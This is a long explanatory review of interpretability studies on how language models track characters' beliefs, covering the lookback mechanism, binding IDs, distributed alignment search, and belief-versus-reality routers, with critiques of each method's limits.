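The result for Llama-2-13B-chat is much better evidence. As with Mistral, the edit contains no information about whether the character noticed the change. The edited model answered both versions correctly in 91% of stories, so in most of them it must have got this information from the text. The same v also raised its score for both versions from 31% to 87% on inferring beliefs from actions, and from 38% to 54% on predicting actions.

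Bortoletto and colleagues describe v as the direction for taking another agent's perspective, but an average of right minus wrong answers might also capture "this answer is right", whatever the question. The edit also improved every model on control stories in which the event changes nothing, such as a musician starting to play while Noor makes a latte. They conclude that the edit does not harm other abilities, but a general bias towards correct answers would have the same effect. Applying v while the model answers questions about where things really are would help distinguish the two explanations.

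### Damaging a few parameters

Another way to look for something specific to theory of mind is to damage part of a model and see which abilities are impaired. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) estimated how much a small change in each parameter would affect a model's errors on theory-of-mind stories. They selected the most sensitive parameters, excluded those that also mattered for ordinary text, and replaced the remaining selected ones with an average value. They report that changing as little as 0.001% of the model's parameters did significant damage. For Llama-3-8B the proportion was 0.003%, or at most about 240,000 of its eight billion parameters.

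The test used Kosinski's false-belief stories and their true-belief controls. Llama-3-8B's average score fell from 61.7% to 49.0%, while random changes to equally few parameters had almost no effect. Its accuracy fell from 48% to 20% on false-belief stories about a moved object, and from 73% to 50.5% on controls in which someone had told the character about the move, making the character's belief true.

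The results for Qwen2-7B fit the idea of theory-of-mind parameters even less well. Its average score fell from 64.7% to 47.8%, but almost all the loss came from the true-belief controls. Its two false-belief scores hardly changed (from 50.0% to 52.5% and from 27.5% to 25.0%). Wu and colleagues also tried many proportions of parameters for each model and reported the one that lowered the theory-of-mind scores most, which makes the damage look larger than if they had tried only one proportion.

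The damaged models also got worse at repeating a text word for word, especially a long one, and most lost accuracy on MMLU. Wu and colleagues trace this to rotary position encoding, which lets attention heads take account of how far apart words are. They found no set of parameters that lowered the scores in Jamba, a model without this encoding. The procedure seems to have impaired the models' ability to track positions in a text, which they need for many tasks besides following Sally's marble.

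### How far language statistics go

Another explanation is that models' answers may reflect which words usually occur together in their training text rather than what a character knows. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open-weight models on 192 short passages. In each, one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it, with or without the first one watching. The passage ends with either "John thinks the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the". Each location is mentioned twice, and the researchers balanced which was mentioned first and which was mentioned last.

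They calculated

log odds = log p(start location) − log p(end location),

which should be positive when John missed the move and negative when he saw it. In 14 of the 41 models, John's knowledge had a statistically reliable effect in the right direction. Average accuracy was only 56.4%, and each tenfold increase in parameters went with about 8 percentage points more. The best models reached 74.5%, against 82.7% for people. The sample did not include the leading closed models, so the gap may not apply to them.

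Trott and colleagues then tested how well the models' probabilities explained the answers of 613 participants. For all 41 models, taking into account whether John saw the move considerably improved the prediction of people's answers, so the probabilities did not capture everything that influenced those answers. The best model's log odds accounted for 26% of the variation in people's answers between passages, and the effect of John's knowledge was larger in people than in any of the models.

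Language statistics account better for a subtler effect. Both people and models chose the object's original location more often after "John thinks" than after "John looks", even though the wording has no bearing on what John saw. Writers may often use "thinks" when the belief could be wrong, and models can learn this association from text. The size of the effect in people was near the middle of the models' range.

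Models may still represent beliefs, because learning to predict stories well might lead them to keep track of what characters know. Language statistics are a rival explanation only if a simple association is enough to produce the answers. The word "thinks" distorts the answers, but it can't by itself explain the effect of John's knowledge, because it occurs equally often in both kinds of passage.

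### Following the facts before following minds

Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) used the same passages in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* to study how the ability develops during training. They tested saved copies of OLMo 2 and Pythia models from different stages. Pythia stayed at chance at every size, probably because it had trained on about a tenth as much text as OLMo 2. The smallest OLMo 2 model also stayed at chance, while those with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved late in the first and main stage of training.

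At the end of that stage, both models still beat chance on the false-belief passages only when the last sentence contained "thinks". With "looks", they did worse than chance. Later training to follow instructions clearly improved the 13-billion-parameter model on the false-belief passages without "thinks", but it still made errors after "thinks" in true-belief passages.

The researchers also asked about the facts of the story, with sentences such as "At the end of the story, the shovel was in the". The 13-billion-parameter model generally improved on these before it improved on false beliefs, and it reached higher accuracy on them. This order would make sense if tracking the situation helps a model track characters' beliefs, but it could also arise if the two were unrelated and the factual task was easier.

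The model could usually name the person who moved an object, but when asked who had originally placed it, it tended to name the mover again. It also made mistakes about the mover's beliefs. In one passage, David stores wine in the garage and Marta later moves it to the fridge. Marta always knows where the wine is, but after "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the model favoured the original location. This tendency was stronger when David had missed the move, as if his false belief had affected the answer about Marta.

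### Shortcuts that remain possible

Memorisation by the probe is now unlikely to explain why the beliefs can be decoded. The phrase "does not see" can't explain it by itself either, because each version of a BigToM story comes with one statement the character believes and one the character doesn't. Trott and colleagues also balanced the order of the locations in their passages, which rules out a strategy of always choosing the first or most recent one.

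A simple combination of cues is harder to exclude. Suppose a model follows the rule "if the text says that the character did not see the change, count the original state as true". This gives the right protagonist label for every false-belief story of Noor's type, and a matching rule covers the true-belief stories. The rule fails if Noor doesn't see the swap but her coworker tells her about it afterwards. It also fails if Noor sees the swap but a customer doesn't. Training a probe only on the original stories and testing it on these two variants would show whether it decodes more than the output of the rule. The errors about Marta make the second test especially important, since a model can't represent Noor's belief properly if it confuses her with someone else.

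## How a model works out what a character believes

To avoid mixing characters up, as OLMo 2 did with Marta and David, a model has to connect each character with what that character did. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (ICLR 2026), Nikhil Prakash and colleagues traced how the instruction-tuned versions of three other models, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B, do this. Their evidence comes mainly from interchange interventions, which test whether a model uses a piece of information, not just whether a probe can read it.

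### Linking names to facts

Suppose a text states that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To answer where Bob lives, a model has to connect Bob with Thailand and not with France. Researchers call this the binding problem. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models solve it by attaching matching labels to a name and its country. Each label is a list of numbers that the model adds to the activation:

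activation at "Bob" = f(Bob) + e₂

activation at "Thailand" = g(Thailand) + a₂

Here f(Bob) and g(Thailand) represent the person and the country, and e₂ and a₂ are the matching labels for the second pair, Bob and Thailand. The first pair, Alice and France, has the labels e₁ and a₁.

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the differences between the labels and used them to swap the labels in LLaMA-30B. The model's accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3% when they swapped only the countries' labels, and to at most 1% when they swapped only the names' labels. When they swapped both, so that each name matched its own country again, accuracy returned to at least 97%. Adding random lists of numbers had almost no effect.

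Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that such labels reflect the order in which things appear. The texts they used listed seven boxes and their contents, starting with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. In Llama-2-7B, they found a direction along which a box's activation shifted with its place in the list. When they moved the activation for Box Z one step along this direction, the model's answer for what the box contained became the stone. After another step, it was often the map. They call this information about order an ordering ID.

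### Pointers, addresses and payloads

Prakash and colleagues needed stories in which they could change one part without making the rest incoherent. In one BigToM story, opening a gate releases water and causes a flood, so the flood makes no sense if the gate stays closed. They therefore wrote a new dataset, CausalToM, in which two characters each fill a container. In the example used below, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The question is what one of the characters believes a container holds.

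The prompt also states that a character has beliefs only about actions they performed or could observe, and that the model should answer "unknown" if a character has no belief about the container. Some stories add sentences about who can see whom. Of the fifteen models tested, only the three named above answered more than 80% of questions correctly both with and without these sentences. Llama-3-70B scored 92% with them and 95% without, while the much smaller Llama-3-8B scored 9% and 35%.

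In the successful models, the researchers found a recurring pattern that they call a lookback. It works much like a cloakroom. The attendant tears a numbered ticket in two, pins one half to the coat and hands the other half to the guest. When the guest returns, the attendant looks for the coat with the same number. In these terms:

- An *ordering ID* is the number on the ticket. It records whether a character, container or drink was the first or second of its kind in the story.
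- An *address* is the half pinned to the coat, a copy of the ordering ID at an earlier word.
- A *payload* is the coat, the information stored next to the address.
- A *pointer* is the guest's half, a copy of the ordering ID at a later word, where the model needs the payload.

Attention heads do the matching. At the later word t, a head multiplies the residual stream r by a table of learned numbers to get a query, q_t = W_Q r_t. At each earlier word s it computes a key in the same way, k_s = W_K r_s. The share of attention that goes from t to s is proportional to

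exp(q_t · k_s / √d),

where d is the length of the two lists. When a pointer at t and an address at s come from the same ordering ID, q_t · k_s is large and the head reads mostly from s. It then copies information from s, including the payload, to t.

Prakash and colleagues suggest why models would learn this. A model processes "beer" before it reaches the question, so how it processes the word can't depend on whether the question is about the beer. Labelling the information lets the model retrieve the right drink when it reaches the question.

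### From Carla's cup to "coffee"

Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the model has to produce the next word from its activation at the colon. Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, does this in five steps.

1. In layers 20 to 34, the activations at the names and containers carry ordering IDs. Bob and the bottle are first, and Carla and the cup are second.
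2. In layers 33 to 38, the activation at "coffee" carries the address "second character, second container" and the payload "second drink". The activation at "beer" carries the corresponding information for the first character, container and drink.
3. By layer 34, the ordering IDs of Carla and the cup have moved from the question to the colon, where they form the pointer "second character, second container". This matches the address at "coffee", so the model fetches "second drink". Prakash and colleagues call this step the binding lookback.
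4. From layer 34 to layer 52, the activation at the colon carries "second drink" but not yet the word "coffee".
5. Between layers 52 and 56, "second drink" acts as a pointer in its turn. It matches the ordering ID of the drink at "coffee", and the model fetches the word itself. This is the answer lookback.

So for almost twenty layers, the model has identified which drink is the answer, but the drink's name is not yet at the position where the model will answer.

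### Why the answer "beer" matters

Prakash and colleagues started with causal mediation analysis, which changes an activation at one place to test whether information that affects the answer passes through it. For example, they asked what Bob believes in a story about David and Carla, to which the right answer is "unknown". They replaced the activation at David's name with the one at Bob's name from a matching story, and checked whether the answer changed to "beer". Repeating this for different words and layers showed where this information travels, but not what it consists of.

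To find that out, the researchers used causal abstraction. They wrote the five steps as a short algorithm with variables such as "number of the correct drink", and matched each variable to a place in the model. They then changed a variable in the algorithm, made the corresponding swap in the model, and compared the algorithm's answer with the model's. They measured success by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of cases in which the two answers agree.

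The most telling experiment uses a second story with different drinks and the order reversed, in which Carla fills a cup with tea and then Bob fills a bottle with water. The question is still what Carla believes the cup contains, so the right answer is "coffee" for the original story and "tea" for the second. The researchers ran the model on the original story but replaced the activation at the colon with the one from the second story. The model's answer should then depend on the information in that activation.

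| Information at the colon in the second story | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| the word "tea" | tea |
| "what Carla put in the cup" | coffee |
| "the first drink" | beer |

When the researchers made the swap anywhere between layers 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer", which is the wrong answer to both questions and doesn't appear in the second story. The swap would have produced "tea" if the model had already copied its answer to the colon. "Beer" makes sense if the activation carried "the first drink", because the first drink is tea in one story and beer in the other. After layer 56, the same swap produced "tea" in all 80 cases, as expected once the model has retrieved the word.

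In a story with two drinks, however, "beer" is the only alternative to "coffee", so an edit that merely made "coffee" less likely could have the same effect. Prakash and colleagues repeated their experiments on Qwen2.5-14B with three characters, three containers and three drinks, and report the same two lookbacks. This makes the alternative explanation less plausible, because only suppressing the original answer would leave two drinks to choose from.

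Researchers tested the addresses with a pair of stories that differ only in the order of their two sentences. The right answer is "coffee" for both. They replaced the activations at "beer" and "coffee" in one story with the activations at the same words in the other. This changed the words' ordering information but not the words themselves. The model then tended to answer "beer", most consistently when the swap was in layers 33 to 38.

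Another experiment changed the ordering IDs at the characters and containers, before the model had copied them anywhere. This had no such effect, because the pointer and the address both changed and still matched. When the researchers kept the activations at the drinks fixed, only the pointer changed, so the two no longer matched and the answer became "beer".

An activation carries much more than a pointer, so for Llama-3-70B the researchers also looked for a small subspace that would produce the same results. They trained a mask to select a few directions and then calculated

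h_new = P h_c + (I − P) h_o.

Here h_o is the activation from the original story and h_c is the activation from the second. P keeps the part of an activation that lies along the chosen directions, and I − P keeps the rest. An earlier version of *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* reports subspaces of about 9 and 30 directions for the experiment with the colon.

Steele, Wen and Han caution in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* that this kind of search can find a subspace that produces the desired answers without being part of the model's own mechanism. This is less of a concern here because swapping the whole activation, which requires no search, gave the same answers.

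### When one character can see the other

Bob didn't fill the cup, so under the rules in the prompt, the right answer to "What does Bob believe the cup contains?" is "unknown". If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the right answer is "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues attribute this change to a visibility lookback. They propose that the model forms a label, which they call a visibility ID, at the sentence about who can see whom. One copy stays there as an address, and another moves to the later words as a pointer. The model then matches the pointer to the address to fetch information about Carla.

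The researchers ran the model on stories in which Bob can't see Carla, but swapped in activations from stories in which the first character can see the second. They checked at which layers the swap changed the model's answer from "unknown" to "coffee".

| Words whose activations they swapped | Layers at which the answer changed |
|---|---|
| the sentences about who can see whom | 10 to 23 |
| the question and the word "Answer:" | after 31 |
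| both | from 10 onwards |

The second story contained different drinks, so the activations from its visibility sentences can't have supplied the word "coffee". They must have changed whether the model treats Bob as knowing what Carla did.

Between layers 24 and 31, neither swap worked alone, but making both together did. Prakash and colleagues explain that a single swap changes either the address or the pointer, so the two no longer match. But the same result would appear if the model copied the information in several parts over those layers. Partway through the copying, some of the information would be at the visibility sentences and some at the question, so a swap would have to change both. The evidence for a pointer is therefore weaker here than in the experiment that produced "beer".

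The researchers conjecture that the payload is the ordering ID of the character whom Bob sees, in this case "second character", which would let the model find the drink that Carla poured. In support of this, the swaps worked less often when they blocked attention from the second visibility sentence to earlier parts of the text. The effect persisted beyond layer 15, by which point they believe the characters' ordering IDs are in place, so the model seems to retrieve something more from the story at that sentence.

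With only two characters, the payload could just as well stand for "the other character" or "everything that happened", since either would produce the answer "coffee". Adding a third character whom Bob can't see would distinguish the two. But with three characters, none of the three models could reliably answer questions about who saw what, so the researchers didn't run that experiment.

### What the restaurant stories leave out

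Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories, enough to show that the effects are real in stories of this kind, especially when a swap works every time. The researchers kept only stories that the model had already answered correctly, so the experiments explain how it succeeds but provide little evidence about why it fails.

A more serious limitation is that no character in these stories has a false belief. No one changes the contents of a container after filling it, so a character either knows what is inside or has no belief about it. The right answer is therefore always either "unknown" or what the container really holds. A nested question counts as "shortcut-solvable" for You and colleagues if, among other things, its answer matches the actual state of the object. By that standard, all these questions are shortcut-solvable.

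In the stories without visibility sentences, Carla believes the cup contains whatever she put in it. To report her belief, a model only needs to connect characters, containers and drinks, much as it connects boxes with their contents. These connections may or may not amount to a concept of belief. The visibility sentences make the task harder because the model then has to recognize that Bob knows about something he didn't do himself.

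The instructions also help, since they tell the model how characters form beliefs and when to answer "unknown". The experiments don't show whether the model would apply the same rule without them. They also don't explain how the model arrives at "unknown" when the question is about Bob and the cup. The pointer "first character, second container" matches neither address, and the published algorithm has no step that turns this mismatch into "unknown".

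The researchers report the same mechanism in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B, but they lacked the computing power to search for subspaces in these models, so they swapped only whole activations.

### Back to Noor's milk

BigToM contains false beliefs, and Prakash and colleagues repeated some of their experiments on it with Llama-3-70B. In one case, the correct answer for the original story, about Noor, was "almond milk", the second state mentioned. The correct answer for an unrelated story was "thrilling plot", the first state mentioned there. When the researchers replaced the final token's activation in Noor's story with the one from the other story between layers 33 and 51, the model answered "oat milk", the first state in Noor's story. After layer 59, the same replacement produced "thrilling plot". These results closely follow the pattern of "beer" and "tea".

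It is less clear that the pointer in Noor's story stands for order of mention. BigToM's template always puts the original state before the changed one, so the pointer could mean either "the first state" or "the state before the change", and both would lead the model to oat milk. In the restaurant stories nothing changes, so only the order can make the difference.

The researchers also swapped activations between stories where the character notices the change and stories where the character misses it. Swapping the activations for the sentence about what the character saw reversed the model's answer up to layer 17, and swapping those for the question reversed it after layer 26. Swapping both reversed it at every layer.

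This kind of test was missing for Mistral. It shows that Llama-3-70B's answer depends on internal information about whether the character noticed the change, even when the resulting belief is false. A simple rule based on the phrase "does not see" could still explain this result. The test also does not show where the model writes a belief inferred this way, or how it distinguishes that belief from the facts.

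Prakash and colleagues call the BigToM results preliminary because they couldn't repeat every experiment. The subspaces also differ between the datasets. At the final token, the pointer to the correct state lies along quite different directions in BigToM and in the restaurant stories. The model seems to go through similar steps in both, but an edit that redirects the pointer in Carla's story might not work in Noor's.

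### Stories with more characters

Ordering IDs work well when a model has to tell the first character from the second, but they become less reliable in longer lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied this in *Mixing Mechanisms*, using nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Their texts describe simple facts rather than beliefs. In one, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves.

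The researchers swapped in an activation from a second text, which says that Ann, the second person listed, loves pie and then asks what Ann loves. If the activation carries the order, the model should answer "jam", the second item in the original text. If it carries Ann's name, the model should answer "ale", which Ann loves in the original text. If it points directly to the word "pie", the model should answer "pie". All three differ from the original answer, "tea", so this design separates the possibilities better than a story with two drinks can.

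In lists of twenty, the order determined the answer mainly near the beginning and the end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and the models relied more on names and direct pointers. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined all three mechanisms in one formula, its predictions for Gemma 2 2B had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula that used only the order scored 0.44, lower than the 0.5 from treating every answer as equally likely.

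These results don't contradict the lookback account, because a name can serve as a pointer just as an ordering ID can. But they suggest that a model reading a story with a dozen characters would not find each one's belief by order alone. In the middle of the lists, the order information was blurred and often led to a neighbouring item. If models handle beliefs the same way, we would expect them to confuse characters who appear next to each other in the middle of a long story more often than they confuse the first character with the last.

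## How a model keeps a character's belief apart from the facts of the story

After reading "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red," a capable language model answers "blue" when asked about Anna's belief and "red" when asked about the cup itself. To do this, it has to keep both colours for the cup and give the right one for each question. The restaurant stories that Prakash and colleagues used couldn't show how a model does this, because no character in them has a false belief.

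The model might label each colour, so that its activation at "blue" means something like "blue, according to Anna". Or it might store both colours in the same way and select one when it reaches the question. Oliver Steele, Jiangtao Wen and Yuxing Han compared these possibilities in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, and their results favour the second. *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, their companion study, asks whether models treat beliefs differently from paintings, dreams or the past. Both papers are preprints from July 2026, and nearly all their evidence comes from short texts built from a few templates, mostly about the colours of objects.

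### Searching for the right directions

Both studies mainly use distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. This method finds which part of an activation to swap in an interchange intervention. Swapping individual numbers in the activation often fails because a network can spread one piece of information over several of them.

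Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that receives two inputs, p and q, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It computes

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q,

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. Suppose p is 0 and q is 1, and a researcher tries to change p to 1 by copying h₁ from a run in which both inputs are 1. The copied value is 0.60, which brings the sum to 1.54, so the network still answers "false". The swap failed because h₁ mixes p with q. If the researcher first rotates the axes by 20 degrees, one of the new coordinates is exactly p and the other is exactly q. Swapping the first one then gives "true".

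In a language model, nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so the method learns it:

1. The researcher picks a place in the model, such as the activation at the word "blue", and decides how many directions to swap.
2. For an original text and a second text, the donor, the researcher works out what the model should answer if the swap changes the intended variable.
3. The procedure rotates both activations, replaces the chosen coordinates of the original with the donor's, rotates the result back, and lets the model finish.
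4. It adjusts the rotation to make the desired answer more likely, without changing the model itself.
5. The researcher tests the final rotation on new pairs of texts.

The chosen coordinates define a subspace. To compare two subspaces, Steele, Wen and Han use a transfer score:

transfer = (effect of the borrowed subspace − effect of a random one) / (effect of the answer's own subspace − effect of a random one).

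A subspace trained on Anna's belief scores 1 on questions about reality if it controls the answers as well as a subspace trained on those questions, and 0 if it does no better than a random subspace.

Because the search trains on the desired answers, it might produce them without finding anything that the model uses. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the search may use any reversible transformation instead of only rotations, it can match any network to any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions. The activations contain enough information about the text for a flexible transformation to work out the answer itself. In their experiments on completing sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, flexible transformations reached 100% accuracy even on untrained language models with random parameters.

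The proof doesn't cover rotations, the only transformations that Steele, Wen and Han allow. This restriction seems reasonable for now, since *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained language model that stores a variable of this kind in a form that rotations would miss. But Sutter and colleagues found that even rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so rotations may also learn part of the task. The flexible transformations failed when the test sentences contained new names. A learned subspace is therefore better evidence if it also works on cases outside its training data.

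### Beliefs that the text states and beliefs the model infers

The first test of this kind compares two ways of learning what a character believes. The text states an asserted belief outright, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue". The reader has to infer a derived belief from what the character saw. For example, Anna might see Ben paint the cup blue but not see Maya paint it green. If Maya painted last, Anna's belief that the cup is blue is out of date.

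The researchers trained one subspace to control answers about asserted beliefs, which the text supplies, and another for derived beliefs, which the model works out. They then applied each subspace to the other kind of story. In base models, which have had no chatbot training, the transfer scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.97. The two subspaces share about three directions. The researchers call this shared subspace the value slot, and it holds the content of both kinds of belief, such as "blue".

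The overlap was less symmetric in the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B. The subspace for derived beliefs still controlled asserted ones well (0.89), but the score for control in the other direction fell to 0.47. The researchers suggest that chat training enlarges the step in which the model derives the belief.

To check whether derived beliefs depend on what Anna saw, they changed the text so that she saw the other painter. The answer changed to that painter's colour in 99% of 200 cases for Qwen2.5-7B, and in almost the same share for Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B. When the text stated Anna's belief, a sentence about what she could see made no difference to the Qwen models' answers and changed 5% of Mistral's. The models must therefore use who saw what when they derive a belief, though a rule such as "find the painter Anna saw and name that painter's colour" would be enough. The researchers think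 the model retrieves the colour through a lookback, but this experiment changed only the text and doesn't show where in the model that happens.

They also asked GPT-4o mini about stories in which the two kinds of information conflict. If the text first stated a belief and Anna then saw someone paint the cup another colour, the model gave the new colour 91% of the time. If she couldn't see the cup being painted, it gave the originally stated colour 84% of the time, so it wasn't simply repeating the last colour. When the text restated her original belief after she had seen the new colour, the model always gave the colour in the restated belief. This behaviour makes sense for a reader who trusts the narrator about what Anna thinks, but the researchers could not inspect GPT-4o mini's internals, so the results don't show whether it has a value slot.

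### The same slot for beliefs and facts

The directions that control the model's answer about Anna have nearly their full effect on its answer about reality too. The transfer between the two was 0.95 in Qwen2.5-14B, 0.89 in Mistral-7B and 0.87 in OLMo-2-7B. It remained high when the researchers repeated the experiment at five depths in Qwen2.5-7B, and when the texts were about materials instead of colours. Transfer should be low if the model labels colours as Anna's belief or as reality, so the slot seems to carry "blue" rather than "blue, according to Anna".

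The model can store "blue" and "red" in the same format and still keep them apart, because they are different words in the text, each with its own activation.

In the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, a linear probe on colour words could tell with 100% accuracy, at every layer from 1 to 28, whether the word belonged to the sentence about Anna's belief or the one about reality. This is not very surprising, because the colour comes shortly after either "Anna believes" or "in reality", and the model can easily carry that information forward. But the information the probe reads is different from the information the subspace controls.

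The probe alone could lead a researcher to conclude that the model stores beliefs and facts in separate formats, while swapping only the value slot could suggest that the model doesn't distinguish them at all, even though its answers show that it does. The researchers had to look at the question to find out how the model selects an answer.

### Switching between Anna's colour and the real one

A swap at the end of the question could succeed either by bringing in a colour from the donor text or by changing which of the story's own colours the model selects. To tell these apart, the researchers gave the donor a third colour.

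Suppose a story says that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red, and the prompt then asks for the cup's colour without mentioning Anna. The models usually answer "red". A second text, the donor, says that someone believes a bowl is green. The researchers copy part of the activation at the end of the donor text into the end of the question about the cup. If the copied part carries a colour, the model should answer "green". If it carries something like "answer according to the belief", the model should answer "blue".

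Each of the main models answered "blue", not "green", in all 90 test cases. Since the donor doesn't mention blue, the models must have taken that colour from the story. In the reverse test, where a model would normally have given Anna's colour, copying from a donor about reality made it answer "red". The researchers call a subspace with this effect a router.

They found that the router for beliefs and the router for reality are largely separate. The table compares this with the value slot.

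| Transfer between belief and reality | Qwen2.5-14B | Mistral-7B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value slot | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Routers (highest score) | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

In further tests on Qwen models, the transfer between routers reached at most 0.28, below the limit of 0.30 that the researchers had set before they tested the other model families. In the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, a router trained with "believes" also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced", so it doesn't depend on one verb.

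Each story contains only two colours, so the swap might work simply by making the model avoid its usual answer. That would turn "red" into "blue", much as suppressing "coffee" would have produced "beer" in the restaurant stories. The separation between the routers is some evidence against this, because a general instruction to give the other colour should work in both directions. But the two directions start from differently worded questions, which may account for part of the separation.

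Adding a second character who believes the cup is brown would be a better test, because it would show whether the router selects *Anna's* belief or just a colour that isn't the real one. With only one believer, the model doesn't have to represent whose belief it is, and OLMo 2's confusion of Marta with David suggests that doing so can be the harder part.

One of the researchers' controls failed. If a question already asks for Anna's belief, copying in the signal for "belief" should change nothing, but in the Qwen models it disrupted some correct answers. In Mistral, the score for keeping the original answer was 0.667, hardly better than the 0.633 for a random subspace, so the control was uninformative there. The researchers attribute the problem to donor activations that differ slightly from those the model normally has at such a question. If they are right, copying in the signal also disturbs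 the activation in other ways.

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered both kinds of question accurately enough for the experiment in only one of five samples of stories, whereas Qwen2.5-14B did so in all five. The results for the larger model are therefore more reliable.

### Removing the router

A swap can show that a router is able to change the answer, but not that the model relies on it for ordinary text. The researchers therefore removed it while the model read an unaltered story and question:

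h_new = h − P h,

where P h is the part of the activation h that lies in the router. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy on questions about belief fell from 95.6% to 0%, and removing the corresponding router for questions about reality lowered accuracy from 100% to 2.2%. The model tended to give the other colour from the story instead of an unrelated answer. Removing a random subspace of the same size, or a router from the wrong position, had almost no effect. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern, though it started at only 60% on belief and 77% on reality.

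Steele, Wen and Han take this as evidence that the model uses the routers in its own processing. It is good evidence, but it doesn't rule out an illusion that Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* A subspace can appear to control an answer because it combines two directions: one that varies with the question but doesn't affect the output, and one that could affect the output but normally stays constant.

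For example, suppose direction d has the value 1 for belief questions and −1 for reality questions, but no later layer uses it. Direction e is always 0 on ordinary text, though raising it would make the model give Anna's colour and lowering it the real one. The search might find the diagonal halfway between d and e. Copying the component along this diagonal from a belief question into a reality question changes (d, e) from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The model then gives Anna's colour because e has risen, even though e doesn't affect its answers on ordinary text.

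Removing the diagonal would be just as misleading. For a belief question, it would change (d, e) from (1, 0) to (½, −½), and the lower e would make the model give the real colour. The researchers saw this result in OLMo 2, so the removal experiment alone can't distinguish a real router from such a diagonal.

The illusion is less likely here than in some other experiments because Steele, Wen and Han worked in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues argue that swaps are less prone to it. Makelov and colleagues found the illusion inside the second component of a layer, where many directions have no effect on the component's output. More direct evidence would come from identifying the attention heads that read the router and showing that they fetch a different colour when it changes.

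### Paintings, dreams and yesterday

A cup can also be blue in a painting or have been blue yesterday. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier argued that expressions such as "in the painting", "yesterday", "if things were different" and "Anna believes" all work the same way. Each opens what he called a mental space, a partial situation in which a thing can have different properties while remaining linked to its counterpart in reality. Theories in formal semantics usually treat these expressions separately because they support different inferences. For example, tense shifts the time a sentence is about, while "if" brings in other possible worlds.

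In the companion study, Steele and colleagues asked which of these views better describes language models. They used three small models, Qwen2.5-3B, Pythia-2.8b and Falcon3-3B, and nine kinds of mental space, including beliefs, dreams, films and reported speech. A typical text gives the colour of a cup in reality and a different colour in a painting, and ends with "Consider the cup." At that last word, probes on Qwen recovered the real colour with 96% accuracy and the painted one with 94%, compared with 25% for guessing. A probe that distinguished painting from reality for one object generally worked for another. On texts about properties such as height or wealth, a direction that separated films from reality also worked across properties.

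The researchers first tried to change the colour the model favoured by steering with an average difference between activations. This changed the answer in 48% of cases, but 20 random directions of the same strength changed it in 16% to 58% of cases. Comparing the steering with only one random direction could therefore have made it look either very effective or useless.

Distributed alignment search did much better. In Qwen, swapping along one learned direction produced the alternative colour in 88% of cases, two directions in 97%, and four directions in all of them. The researchers then used a smaller set of five kinds of space to test whether a subspace trained on one kind, such as hypothetical statements, also worked on another, such as texts about beliefs. Average transfer was 0.73 in Qwen, 0.89 in Pythia and 0.71 in Falcon3. They had decided in advance that 0.7 or more would count as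 a single shared mechanism. Qwen and Falcon3 passed only narrowly, and each scored below 0.7 in at least one of three runs. Dreams and films weren't among the five kinds, so the evidence that they share the mechanism comes from probes.

It is also somewhat unclear what transferred. Swapping along a single random direction produced the alternative colour in 58% of cases, because the donor text contained that colour and some of this information carried over. A subspace that encoded colours rather than the choice between spaces could therefore also transfer well. The researchers checked this for paintings in three Qwen models by using donors with a different colour. The answer changed to the painted colour in the story, and the donor's colour appeared in at most 13% of cases. So the models seem to have a router for paintings. Repeating the transfer from hypotheticals to beliefs with such donors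 would show whether the two share a router.

A further experiment complicates the claim that one router serves every space. "Alice used to believe the cup was blue" describes a past belief, which may differ from her present one. In Qwen2.5-14B, past and present beliefs shared the value slot, with a transfer of 0.90, but the router for past beliefs had no effect on questions about present ones, and vice versa. The routers were also separate in a chat version of OLMo 2.

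The number of colours may explain why a router for hypotheticals works for beliefs, while one for past beliefs doesn't work for present beliefs. When a text has one real colour and one alternative, a signal meaning "not the real one" is enough to select the alternative. When Alice's past belief, her present belief and reality can all differ, the model needs a more specific signal. Steele and colleagues leave open whether two simple spaces, such as a belief and a painting, have separate routers when they occur together.

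### Whether beliefs are a special case

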